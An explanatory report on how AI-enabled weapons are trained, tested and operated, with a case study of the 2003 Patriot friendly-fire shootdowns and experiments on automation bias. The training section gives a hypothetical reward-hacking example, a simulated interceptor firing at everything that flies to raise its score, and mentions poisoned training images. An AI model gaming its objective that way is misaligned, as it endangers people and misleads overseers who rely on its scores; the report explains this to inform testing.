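# Training Operators and Testing AI-Enabled Weapons in Operational Use

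## How AI-enabled weapons are built, operated and tested

An AI-enabled weapon is a weapon, or a tool that helps people choose or strike targets, in which a trained model does part of the work. The model is software that learns from a large number of examples how to do a task, such as telling a tank from a tractor, instead of following rules written by engineers. Such models guide drones in the last seconds of flight, detect objects in surveillance images and help military staff plan strikes. Armed forces have long experience of testing weapons and training crews, mostly with aircraft, missiles and other hardware. According to *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force by the National Academies, the country's scientific advisory body, the methods developed for that hardware do not carry over directly to AI.

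Most of the public record and much of the vocabulary are American. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since 2025) classifies weapons by whether an operator or the weapon selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further action by an operator. The Pentagon calls an autonomous weapon operator-supervised if an operator watches it and can step in.

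A weapon's class depends on how it is used as well as how it is engineered. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), published in the law and policy journal Just Security, gives the example of the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril. They can carry out a whole mission alone, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025, pilots chose the final targets on their screens, while software on each drone could hold its course after the radio link failed and identify targets by camera. Russia's V2U drone, by contrast, can reportedly find, select and attack a target without an operator.

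The division of labour between people and AI may shift further. Revised American targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, describes humans initiating actions today and AI initiating them in future systems while people monitor, according to a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

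### From examples to a model on a weapon

Ordinary software follows rules that one programmer wrote and another can read. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes testing such programs, even sophisticated ones, as nothing new. Machine learning creates new problems for testers.

Developers usually start training a target recogniser with thousands of images, each labelled with the right answer, such as "tank", "lorry" or "nothing". The training software runs an image through the model, compares the output with the label, and adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numerical settings) slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over the whole collection until the errors stop falling. Developers decide beforehand how to count errors, and this formula, called the objective function, is the procedure's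 only guide to what counts as a good answer. A vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, none with a plain meaning of its own, so nobody can read them to find out how the finished model handles snow.

The training data may already be flawed at this point. Labels may be wrong, an enemy may have added doctored images, or some kinds of object may appear far too often. The Department of Defense guidebook calls the result of such overrepresentation "giraffing", because a model trained on too many pictures of giraffes reports giraffes in pictures that contain none. Developers who are short of real images may add synthetic ones, but these help only if they share the statistical patterns that matter in the field, and neither developers nor operators know in advance which patterns those are. The operator sees none of these problems, only a box around a vehicle and a word next to it.

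Some tasks, such as steering through air defences or jamming a radar that keeps changing its signal, are judged by their final outcome because there is no right answer for each moment. For these, developers use reinforcement learning, which is trial and error, usually in a simulator. The model takes a long series of actions, the simulator returns a score, and the training software makes high-scoring choices more likely next time. This can produce two faults that are hard to notice. The simulator may differ from the real world, so that a tactic works only against simulated missiles. The model may also score well without doing the task as its developers intended, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a simulated interceptor that earns a point for every drone it destroys, and loses nothing for wasted shots or wrong targets, could get an excellent score by firing at everything that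 flies.

During training, developers check progress on a validation set, which is made up of examples kept out of training. Often they split their data into several parts, train on all but one, check on the remaining part, and rotate. They use the results to adjust the design and decide when to stop training. Because the validation images come from the same source as the training images, they have the same gaps. If the collection has no images with snow, validation won't show whether the model fails in snow. Validation scores also overstate the model's performance, since developers have picked the version that does best on that set.

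After training, developers run the model on a test set, typically 10 to 30% of the original data, which they have not used for training or validation. This is a fairer check, but the test data often still comes from the same source as the training data. For that reason, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets rules for operational tests, also calls for an independent test dataset that the testers hold back and the developers have never seen.

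The choice of score matters as much as the choice of data. Suppose 1,000 vehicles pass a camera and ten of them are missile launchers. The model flags eight of the launchers and 20 harmless lorries. It has sorted 978 vehicles correctly, so its accuracy is 97.8%. Its recall, the share of real launchers that it found, is 80%. Its precision, the share of its alarms that were right, is 8 out of 28, or 29%. Despite the model's high accuracy, a crew that fired at every alarm would hit a lorry in five cases out of seven.

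The last step is deployment. A weapon has limited space, power and computing capacity, so engineers may compress the model or convert it to run on a different chip, and either change can alter its behaviour. The weapon's camera may also differ from the cameras that took the training images. The model on a drone can therefore produce different outputs from the version that passed laboratory tests, even if both have the same name.

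### Distribution shift

Even an exact copy of a well-made model can perform worse in the field than in testing. The usual cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use.

A hypothetical recogniser is right 98% of the time in clear weather and 68% of the time in snow. Its overall accuracy is the average of these figures, weighted by how often each kind of weather occurs. Testers who run 90% of their trials in clear weather would measure 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 68 = 95%. In a campaign fought half in snow, the same model would score 0.5 × 98 + 0.5 × 68 = 83%. The error rate more than triples, from 5% to 17%, only because the mix of weather has changed. Neither overall score is much use to a crew in a snowstorm, because the model is wrong about one time in three in snow.

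Testers can partly fix this by reporting the score for each condition separately and letting the commander weight the scores for the campaign at hand. This works only if there are enough trials in each condition. In a test of 100 trials, ten would be in snow, and seven right answers out of ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 89%. It also works only for conditions that somebody thought to include; if the testers had run no trials in snow, they would have reported 98%.

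Many machine learning failures have no visible boundary such as the onset of snow. For an aircraft, engineers can define an operating envelope, the range of heights, speeds and weather conditions in which it has been shown to perform as expected. Behaviour inside the envelope mostly changes smoothly, and engineers can use physics to anticipate exceptions, such as those near the speed of sound. With many trained models, a very small change in the input can flip the output, and the Department of Defense guidebook warns that failures may be scattered throughout the range of normal use rather than concentrated at its edges. Testers who try a few points and assume the model behaves similarly between them would then overestimate its performance. The guidebook recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately, and searching for the worst case by using each test result to choose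 the next test.

Conditions also change after fielding. Enemies repaint vehicles, build decoys and alter their tactics, so a model that worked well in the first month of a war may work poorly by the sixth. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter of the Air Force study, treats it as certain that deployed models will encounter conditions absent from their training data. To detect the decline, a force has to record the model's inputs and outputs and compare them with the training data. A weapon built only to fly and strike may not carry the equipment to do this.

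### Developmental and operational tests

In a developmental test, engineers check whether a system meets its specification. An operational test checks whether the system works for its mission when ordinary military users operate it in realistic conditions. US law, as published by govinfo, defines an operational test as a field test under realistic combat conditions to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable for use in combat by typical military users. The same statute establishes the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose Pentagon office oversees operational tests independently of the programmes that develop the weapons.

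A developmental test might establish the recogniser's 95% figure. An operational test would put the recogniser on the vehicle with a regular crew, at the pace of a real fight, and count how often the crew struck the right target in time. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) calls for equipment that represents what the force will field, trained operators, realistic threats and the full range of environments, including relevant extremes. DOT&E's *Realistic Operational Conditions* adds typical maintainers and end-to-end testing. The think tank CNAS (2025) points out that technical measures of a module may not correlate directly with operational performance. For example, a recogniser can be accurate but too slow, or it can raise so many false alarms that the crew switches it off.

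In the traditional American sequence, as the National Academies describe it, a new aircraft went through developmental tests and then operational tests. An aircraft that failed the operational tests went back to the engineers, and one that passed went to the forces. Some further development and testing might follow until the Air Force declared the system fully operational, at which point testing ended. This sequence suited hardware that stays the same. The thousandth missile off a production line closely resembles the ones that testers fired, and testers can use known physics to estimate what would happen between their test points. The National Academies say the approach served most Air Force weapons well for some 70 years, but conclude that it fails for AI.

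Retraining changes parameters throughout a model. If developers add snow scenes and retrain the recogniser, it may get clear-weather scenes wrong that it used to get right. Even two training runs on the same data can produce different models, so a passed test applies only to the version tested. Freezing that version would keep the result valid for the old conditions, but the conditions would go on changing. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a page by the office for developmental testing, therefore concludes that fixed configurations for testing are "a thing of the past" and that assessment has to continue after fielding.

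That is expensive because programmes must keep test teams, simulators and data collections that they would once have wound down. Units at the front also often lack the radio bandwidth to send recordings home for retraining. Delay carries its own risk if troops are under attack in the meantime. Under a Pentagon memorandum of September 2026 on counter-drone weapons, reported in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders must weigh the risk of waiting alongside the risk of use. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Whether an AI-enabled weapon can be reviewed again after retraining therefore depends largely on whether the retrained model counts as a material change.

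### Intended behaviour

Both kinds of test need a standard. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, requires testing and training to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will function as anticipated in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. In July 2026 the directive was under a 90-day review ordered by the White House.

A system behaves as intended when it performs its assigned task and no others, and when its operator can predict its behaviour and stop it. The measures in the Department of Defense manual similarly cover how often a system performs its assigned tasks correctly, how often it performs unintended ones, and how well users can foresee its actions and react to unexpected ones.

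A weapon that scores well on one part may still score badly on the others. A drone might destroy every tank in its search area, as assigned, and then fly on to attack a tractor in the next valley, which nobody told it to do. Even on paper, it can be hard to define which actions fall within the assigned task. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks seen 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for single tanks that seem to have belonged to the formation, and testers cannot mark its behaviour right or wrong until someone decides.

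To prevent a failure, an operator has to both predict it and stop the system in time. A stop button is of little use to an operator who cannot tell that something is about to go wrong, or who finds out a second before impact. Testers can assess this ability only in trials that include people, because it depends on the human-machine team, meaning the operator and the AI system judged together.

### The workforce

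According to the Department of Defense's announcement of the directive, anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. ExecutiveGov reports that, under the 2026 memorandum on counter-drone weapons, delivering a system counts as success only if operators have the training and permissions to use it lawfully and safely. Four groups have most of the responsibility, and each makes a different judgement.

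Operators must judge, often in seconds, whether to act on the system's output. In doing so they must resist automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Commanders who approve a weapon's use must judge whether the place, season, enemy and mission fall within the conditions in which it has been shown to work. Maintainers must judge whether the sensors, computer and model version on a given weapon match those that passed the test. Testers must judge how far their results hold beyond the trials they ran, and when a change in the model or in combat conditions requires new trials.

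## Patriot missile crews in Iraq, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army crews shot down two friendly jets with Patriot, a ground-based system for destroying aircraft and missiles. Three airmen died. Both times, Patriot's computer had reported an incoming missile that did not exist. In the first shootdown, the crew had about a minute at most to decide whether to believe the report.

Engineers wrote the rules that Patriot's computer used to classify objects on radar, and the system did not use machine learning. In semi-automatic mode it fires only when an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who began studying Patriot in the late 1970s, traces the logic of the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space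 (*Patriot Wars*, 2017). Patriot works at lower altitudes, in crowded skies, where mistakes are much more likely.

The shootdowns are still probably the most studied case of crews supervising an automated weapon. An operator who watches an AI-enabled weapon and steps in when it errs has much the same job as the Patriot crews, and few other combat failures of this kind have produced so many public findings. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, examines the shootdowns alongside those of three airliners. The Australian Army's professional website, The Cove, uses the loss of the British jet as a lesson for soldiers about to receive a new air-defence system.

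### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March (22 March in Britain), a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF Board of Inquiry's findings, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on its radar screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming directly towards the battery. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew fired in self-defence and hit the Tornado, killing both men aboard. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* names them as the pilot, Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, and the navigator, Flight Lieutenant David Williams.

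According to the Board, the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley's (2007) review of the Army's work on fitting the system to its users, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the time at less than 10 seconds. The two figures may measure different parts of the engagement.

The crew knew very little about the air traffic around it. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. It had no codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used. Its equipment for Mode 4, the encrypted form, was working, but the Tornado's was not. The Board thought a power failure was the most likely cause, and found that some power failures gave the aircrew no warning.

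US Central Command, which ran the war, held its own investigation. It concluded that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, some Patriot units left the computer in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby. The system then could not fire until someone switched a launcher to "ready", which gave commanders time to check again.

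On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s flying south after bombing Baghdad passed near the Karbala Gap, where a Patriot battalion was protecting advancing troops against a possible chemical attack. The battalion's system reported a ballistic missile heading toward the area it was defending. The tactical director, the officer in charge of the battalion's air battle, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the director wanted only to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying one of the F/A-18s back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk.

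Accounts differ on what the system had detected. According to CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy and is separate from CNAS, Patriot misidentified a real aircraft. An American radar plane had reported the jets as friendly, but Patriot failed to match that report with its own track, labelled the jets as unknown, and then classified the leading one as a ballistic missile. The operator had not been monitoring the available information and did not examine the track before giving the order. The system fired a few seconds later. In Hawley's account, radar interference had created a false track where there was no object. The interceptor, which uses its own seeker in the last part of its flight, found White's aircraft while searching for the nonexistent missile.

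According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, Central Command's published summary states that two batteries mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers violated launch procedures, but it does not explain why the batteries misidentified it. A Washington Post story kept in the AI Incident Database reports that Central Command took more than 20 months to release the findings. None of these accounts gives the time between the first alarm and the director's order.

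### Why the crews trusted the computer

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its defended areas, and none of them did any damage. The task force also found three shortfalls behind the shootdowns, though it cautioned that the data were often insufficient to establish exact causes. Mode 4 IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air-defence systems did not share a common picture of the sky. Patriot also operated largely automatically, with operators trained to trust the software, which suited a heavy missile attack but not the war in Iraq, in which coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

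Even a very low error rate was dangerous because there were so many friendly flights and so few enemy missiles. Patriot wrongly shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000, but those two shootdowns made up 18% of the system's 11 engagements. Mistakes were also too rare for most crews to learn about them on the job, so crews needed to see examples in training.

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked the Army Research Laboratory to explain how the shootdowns had happened. Hawley and colleagues found that Patriot had misclassified radar tracks in a series of operational tests. Developers had not fully corrected the problem, and information about it had not reached training courses, tactics or unit procedures. Crews still believed that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles.

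The Army's board of inquiry criticised the training for "rote drills". Crews practised fixed sequences and passed evaluations by performing them properly, so they and their commanders mistook skill at routines for readiness to fight. The Army also tended to put inexperienced soldiers in key positions, and after Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War it had reduced crews' experience and training. Hawley concluded that the crews showed automation bias, which other researchers have studied in controlled experiments, but he warned against blaming operators too much for doing what the Army had taught them.

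### Why earlier tests did not warn them

The Army had several warnings before 2003. In Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Philip Coyle, a former head of DOT&E, recalls that joint tests in the early 1990s found communications problems in telling friend from foe. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 on the dangers of automation in air defence and unsuccessfully urged developers to be cautious with the automatic mode.

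The operational tests revealed the misclassifications, but the Army assumed that operators would compensate for the computer's errors and never tested whether they could. Human-factors specialists mostly examined controls and displays and gave out questionnaires, as they had when operators ran the system by hand. The questionnaires could not reveal faults that soldiers had never heard of. When tests did reveal human errors, officials often dismissed them as isolated training issues that units could fix later, and Hawley found that most of these problems never received attention.

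The Army had a formal process for correcting faults in equipment but not in training. Before the Army released a system, its programme manager had to submit a plan for correcting equipment faults, and an independent evaluator checked progress. The evaluator could tell the commands responsible for training about training faults, but judged that it had no authority to make them respond. Even when a software fault was reported to engineers through the formal process, warning crews about it depended on somebody choosing to act.

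Hawley saw this firsthand in 2006, when the Army tested new software meant to correct the problems of the war. The test crews completed their scheduled training without reaching the required performance. This weakened the test, because a poor result could come from the software, the crew or both. Planners scripted events to work around the crews' weaknesses, but friendly-fire shootdowns like those in Iraq, and the conditions that lead to them, were still frequent. Army evaluators concluded that the software required more of operators than the Army's training standard provided. Hawley's team nevertheless came under enormous pressure to support its release, and the formal release request mostly ignored the human problems.

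### What Hawley proposed and what the Army changed

In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley argues that operators needed enough technical and tactical knowledge to question the computer's classification, which more repetitions of the same drills would not give them. His team recommended deliberate practice, in which trainees work repeatedly with expert instructors on hard cases chosen to stretch their skills. Hawley also quotes an unclassified passage from the Defense Science Board's classified report, which similarly recommended training crews on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

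The team built a demonstration course with the Army's air-defence school and tried it on soldiers from an operational Patriot unit. Hawley reports good results but gives no scores. The Army let units acquire the extra training equipment but did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered the most important part. The Army also kept moving soldiers between jobs too quickly for them to develop expertise, which takes several years.

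A new control setting called Weapon Safe requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement, and the Army also added more oversight to the chain of command for firing decisions. Courses began to include incidents like those of 2003 and to teach trainees how to check the computer's classification. Hawley thinks the Army's acceptance that the system can be wrong was perhaps the most important change. By 2017, however, training had not become substantially longer, and similar incidents still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

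### How far training could have prevented the deaths

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy report that cites Patriot among other weapons, argues that brittleness and opacity are design problems rather than operator problems, because the conditions for oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service. Hawley partly agrees. People are bad at watching a machine for hours and then stepping in within seconds, and Hawley doubts that any amount of training makes them reliable at it.

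The missing identification signal is the strongest single explanation for the Tornado shootdown. The RAF Board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the misclassification and the launch, however badly the Army had trained the Patriot crew. The absence of Mode 1 codes is a weaker explanation. The Board counted it as a contributory factor, but the codes would have made no difference if a power failure had disabled all of the Tornado's IFF.

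The software and the doctrine also contributed. Engineers had based the computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles on missiles from all over the world, so the criteria were broad enough that a jet descending to land could meet them. The Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known Iraqi threat. Crews had also learned a doctrine of firing early. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

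Better training could have saved Main and Williams only if it had led the crew to wait. According to the Ministry of Defence summary, the crew was fully trained, but on generic threats rather than on Iraqi ones or on recognising false alarms. A crew that had practised with false alarms might have used its minute to query the neighbouring battery. But it would have had to hold fire when a missile appeared to be coming straight at it, there was no IFF reply, and the rules allowed it to shoot. Better training probably would not have prevented the two deaths without a change in doctrine.

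The case for training is stronger with the F/A-18, because the director apparently misunderstood the effect of the order that led to the launch. A director who had practised with launchers on standby and batteries in automatic mode would have been much more likely to know that ordering the launchers to "ready" would cause them to fire. That knowledge would have given the crew more time, but it would not have shown them that the missile track was false. If CNA is right about the track, a trained operator could have used that time to find the radar plane's report that the jets were friendly. If Hawley is right that the track was not an aircraft, the crew would have had to recognise radar interference while fearing a chemical attack.

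The Army's board of inquiry found enough evidence to abort the interceptor after launch and recommended a reprimand for the director. Hawley thought this was unwarranted and attributed it to hindsight. Training alone might well have saved White, but Weapon Safe would have protected more reliably against this particular mistake, because the launchers would not have fired without explicit consent even if the director had forgotten which mode they were in.

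## Experiments on how operators rely on AI advice

The Patriot crews believed false alarms partly because the Army had trained them to trust the computer. Researchers have studied this kind of mistake in experiments where people make a judgement, receive advice from a machine that is sometimes wrong, and decide whether to change their answer. Because the researchers know the right answer and control the advice, they can measure how often people follow wrong advice, and whether people who know more about AI do so less often.

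Automation bias produces errors of commission, in which a person acts on a machine's wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, the rejection of advice that is better than one's own judgement. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the American cruiser USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overruled it under extreme stress.

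### Calibrated reliance

An operator avoids both faults through calibrated reliance, which means following the AI only where it is more reliable than the operator. Suppose an operator working alone identifies 80% of vehicles correctly in any weather. The AI is right 90% of the time in clear weather and 60% in snow, and half of the cases occur in each.

| What the operator does | Clear weather | Snow | Overall |
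|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Always follows the AI | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Follows the AI only in clear weather | 90% | 80% | 85% |

An operator who always follows this AI does worse than one who switches it off. If the operator follows it in a fraction *p* of cases, regardless of the weather, the overall score is 80 − 5*p* per cent, so changing how often the operator follows it cannot raise the score above 80 per cent. The operator gains the extra five points only by knowing when to follow the AI.

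The operator must also recognise the conditions. If the operator misjudges the weather in a fraction *m* of cases, the score falls to 85 − 15*m* per cent, and the benefit disappears once *m* reaches one third. Few people would mistake snow for sunshine that often, but an operator could easily fail to notice that a vehicle's paint or the camera angle was unlike anything in the training data.

Experiments show the same trade-off between relying on AI advice too much and too little. In *Adjust for Trust (2025)*, the more people trusted an AI, the more often they changed their answers to match its advice, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.95. People with high trust accepted more wrong advice, and people with low trust rejected more good advice. A course that only made crews more trusting, or only more suspicious, would therefore reduce one kind of error but increase the other.

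### How readily people follow a machine

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested how easily useless advice could change people's minds. Participants played the operator of an armed drone visiting 12 sites. At each site, they saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed, the participant answered again, and finally the participant fired a missile or withdrew. The robot said it could process such images but might make mistakes. It could not process them, and the researchers had programmed it to disagree half the time, whether or not the participant was right.

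In the first experiment, 135 students reversed their judgement in 58.3% of the cases in which the robot disagreed. Their accuracy in those cases was 53.8%, compared with 72.1% for first answers. In the second, 423 American adults recruited online reversed their judgement in 67.3% of such cases, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. When the robot agreed, almost everyone kept their answer. Decisions to fire or withdraw followed the same pattern. A lifelike robot made little difference. Participants reversed 65.1% of the time when the adviser was a plain machine that gave its verdicts in a text box, which is closer to what a military operator would see.

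Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and the participants did trust the robot far more than it deserved, but they had little chance to discover this because nobody told them after each trial who had been right. A robot that was right 90% of the time would have disagreed with a typical student in about four of the 12 trials, while the random robot disagreed in six, and few people could detect so small a difference. Students who reversed their answers had also been unsure of them, rating their confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs, so it was not foolish to defer to a robot that claimed to be built for the task. The experiment is better read as evidence of what people do when they have no information about a machine's reliability. An operator is in much the same position when a weapon operates in conditions in which nobody has tested it.

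Bad advice may also damage a person's own judgement. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. If the same happens to crews, an operator who has to decide alone when the AI fails may be less accurate than the 80% assumed in the worked example.

### Whether knowing about AI helps

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024, Horowitz and Kahn tested how people's reliance on AI changes with their knowledge of it. They surveyed about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples represented the adult population, except in Russia and China, where they covered only city dwellers.

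Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. They practised on five images with feedback, then judged ten more in which part of the aircraft was hidden, with seven or ten seconds for each. After most answers, a supposed team member recommended an identification, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether this adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had undergone extensive testing and training or was still going through them, and whether its advice was right.

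Horowitz and Kahn also scored each participant's background in AI from two quiz questions, how much the person had heard about AI, and their experience with programming and AI applications. People with the least background changed their answers after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn liken this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their grasp of a subject. In their view, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little think they understand it, and people who know more have learned its limits.

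A short familiarisation course might therefore make soldiers rely on AI more than they would without one. The survey cannot establish this, because the researchers measured what people already knew and taught them nothing. The drop at the top of the curve also depends on few people. Three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on a background scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly.

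A more basic problem is that switching is not always a mistake. Participants got only 53% of the practice images right, barely better than chance, so many had good reason to defer to an adviser that had passed extensive tests. A better measure is whether people switched at the right times. For participants who had done poorly in practice, Horowitz and Kahn compared switches that corrected a mistake with switches that introduced one. The share of corrections rose from about 50% among those with little AI background to nearly 70% among those with the most. This is some evidence that people with more AI background, who followed advice less often, also chose better when to follow it.

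Survey participants with above-average trust in AI switched more often when they heard that the system had been extensively tested. For those with below-average trust, this information mattered less than their general opinion of the technology. Reporting good test results may therefore do little to persuade a sceptical crew.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. Those are percentages of all trials in these rounds, including those where the AI was right. When the researchers counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex,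 practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

Cadets also paid more attention than civilians to how thoroughly the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested, and 4.6% when testing was still under way. Civilians changed theirs at almost the same rate in both cases, 11.7% and 11.4%.

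West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and they scored well above the civilians on AI knowledge. Kahn and colleagues suggest that this education helped, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. In their statistical model, people with more AI background were no less likely to follow wrong advice. The groups also differed in other ways. Cadets had chosen a military career, more of them were men (72%, compared with 43% of the civilians), and they took the survey three years later, after chatbots had become common. They were also much better at the task, with 77% correct in practice compared with 52%, although practice scores did not predict errors in the model either.

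Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that whatever protected cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to take good advice. This finding is harder to accept because the cadets' figure probably includes many trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer and there was nothing to reject. The figure comes from 516 trials, which is about the number of all AI trials in the easier rounds.

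In *Train Yourself as an LLM (2026)*, people who role-played the training of a language model scored higher on an AI literacy scale than a control group, 55.2 against 51.4. They did better on questions about data and how AI works, but not significantly better on questions about recognising when an AI is trying to persuade them. These questionnaires measure knowledge rather than behaviour, so a soldier could improve on every score without making better decisions.

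Having relevant knowledge at the right moment may not stop people from following wrong AI advice. *Misplaced Trust (2020)* describes people who could usually do a task correctly by themselves, had information showing that the system's confidence was very low, and had the expertise to understand it. They still followed wrong recommendations, though less often than correct ones. More practical instruction had better results in a flight-simulator experiment summarised in *Check the box!*, a study of AI in recruitment. Researchers told some participants about automation bias and encouraged them to verify what the system reported, and those participants performed better than a control group.

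### Teaching where a model fails

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI (2025)* argues for teaching users how AI systems work and where they fall short, but notes that a benchmark score of 85% may mean little to an ordinary user. In the worked example, the operator needs to know how the AI performs in snow, which its average accuracy of 75% doesn't show. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) developed a four-step training method that teaches this kind of fact directly. In their main test, people had to say whether blurred photographs taken from cars showed a traffic light.

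1. **Find the regions.** Twenty-five people judged images alone and then with the AI, and the researchers recorded their answers and whether they used the AI's. Software converted each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images had similar numbers. It then searched for groups of images in which the rule "use the AI" or "ignore the AI" would remove the most errors compared with people's existing habits. For example, if people who ignored the AI got 30 out of 100 night-time images wrong and the AI got ten wrong, the rule "use the AI" would save 20 errors. Each group had to be of a useful size, and the same rule had to suit most of its images.

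2. **Describe them.** A language model wrote a short description of each group from captions of images inside and outside it. The software looked for an outside image that fitted the description well and an inside image that fitted it badly, and the language model used these counterexamples to revise its text. One early description mentioned a highway at night but missed that the road was empty of cars, and the counterexamples corrected this.

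3. **Show examples.** A learner judged an image from the group with the AI's answer on view, then found out whether each of them was right. The learner next saw the rule, the description, the accuracy of people and of the AI on such images, and a gallery of further examples. At the end, learners repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

4. **Test the team.** Learners judged 20 images with the AI's help, and the researchers compared their accuracy with that of people who had skipped the lessons.

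Each group had about 50 participants, all recruited online. The AI alone was right 79.0% of the time and people alone 78.5%. People who used the AI without the lessons scored 77.2%, slightly worse than either. People who had taken the lessons scored 82.6%, which was 5.4 percentage points higher than the untrained group. They also answered faster, taking 5.9 seconds per image instead of 7.8.

Everyone in the study, including the untrained group, saw a card giving the AI's purpose, the origin of its training images (New York and the San Francisco Bay Area) and its average accuracy. The card also listed accuracy by type of scene, including 62% for images with one to four traffic lights and 86% for images with none. The untrained group still did no better with the AI than they would have done alone. The study had no group without the card, so the card's own effect is unknown, but any improvement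 from the lessons was beyond what people achieved with this general information about the model.

It is less certain which part of the lessons helped. Mozannar and colleagues gave another group practice and feedback on images chosen by an older method, without the descriptions or rules. That group scored 80.4%, a difference of 2.2 points from the full lessons, which could easily be chance in groups of this size. Some of the gain may therefore come simply from practising with the AI and seeing its mistakes. But the descriptions probably help somewhat. In the team's earlier version of the training, described in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars (2021)*, learners had to work out their own guidelines from examples. Only half of them correctly identified the AI's weak areas, and that half performed significantly better than the rest.

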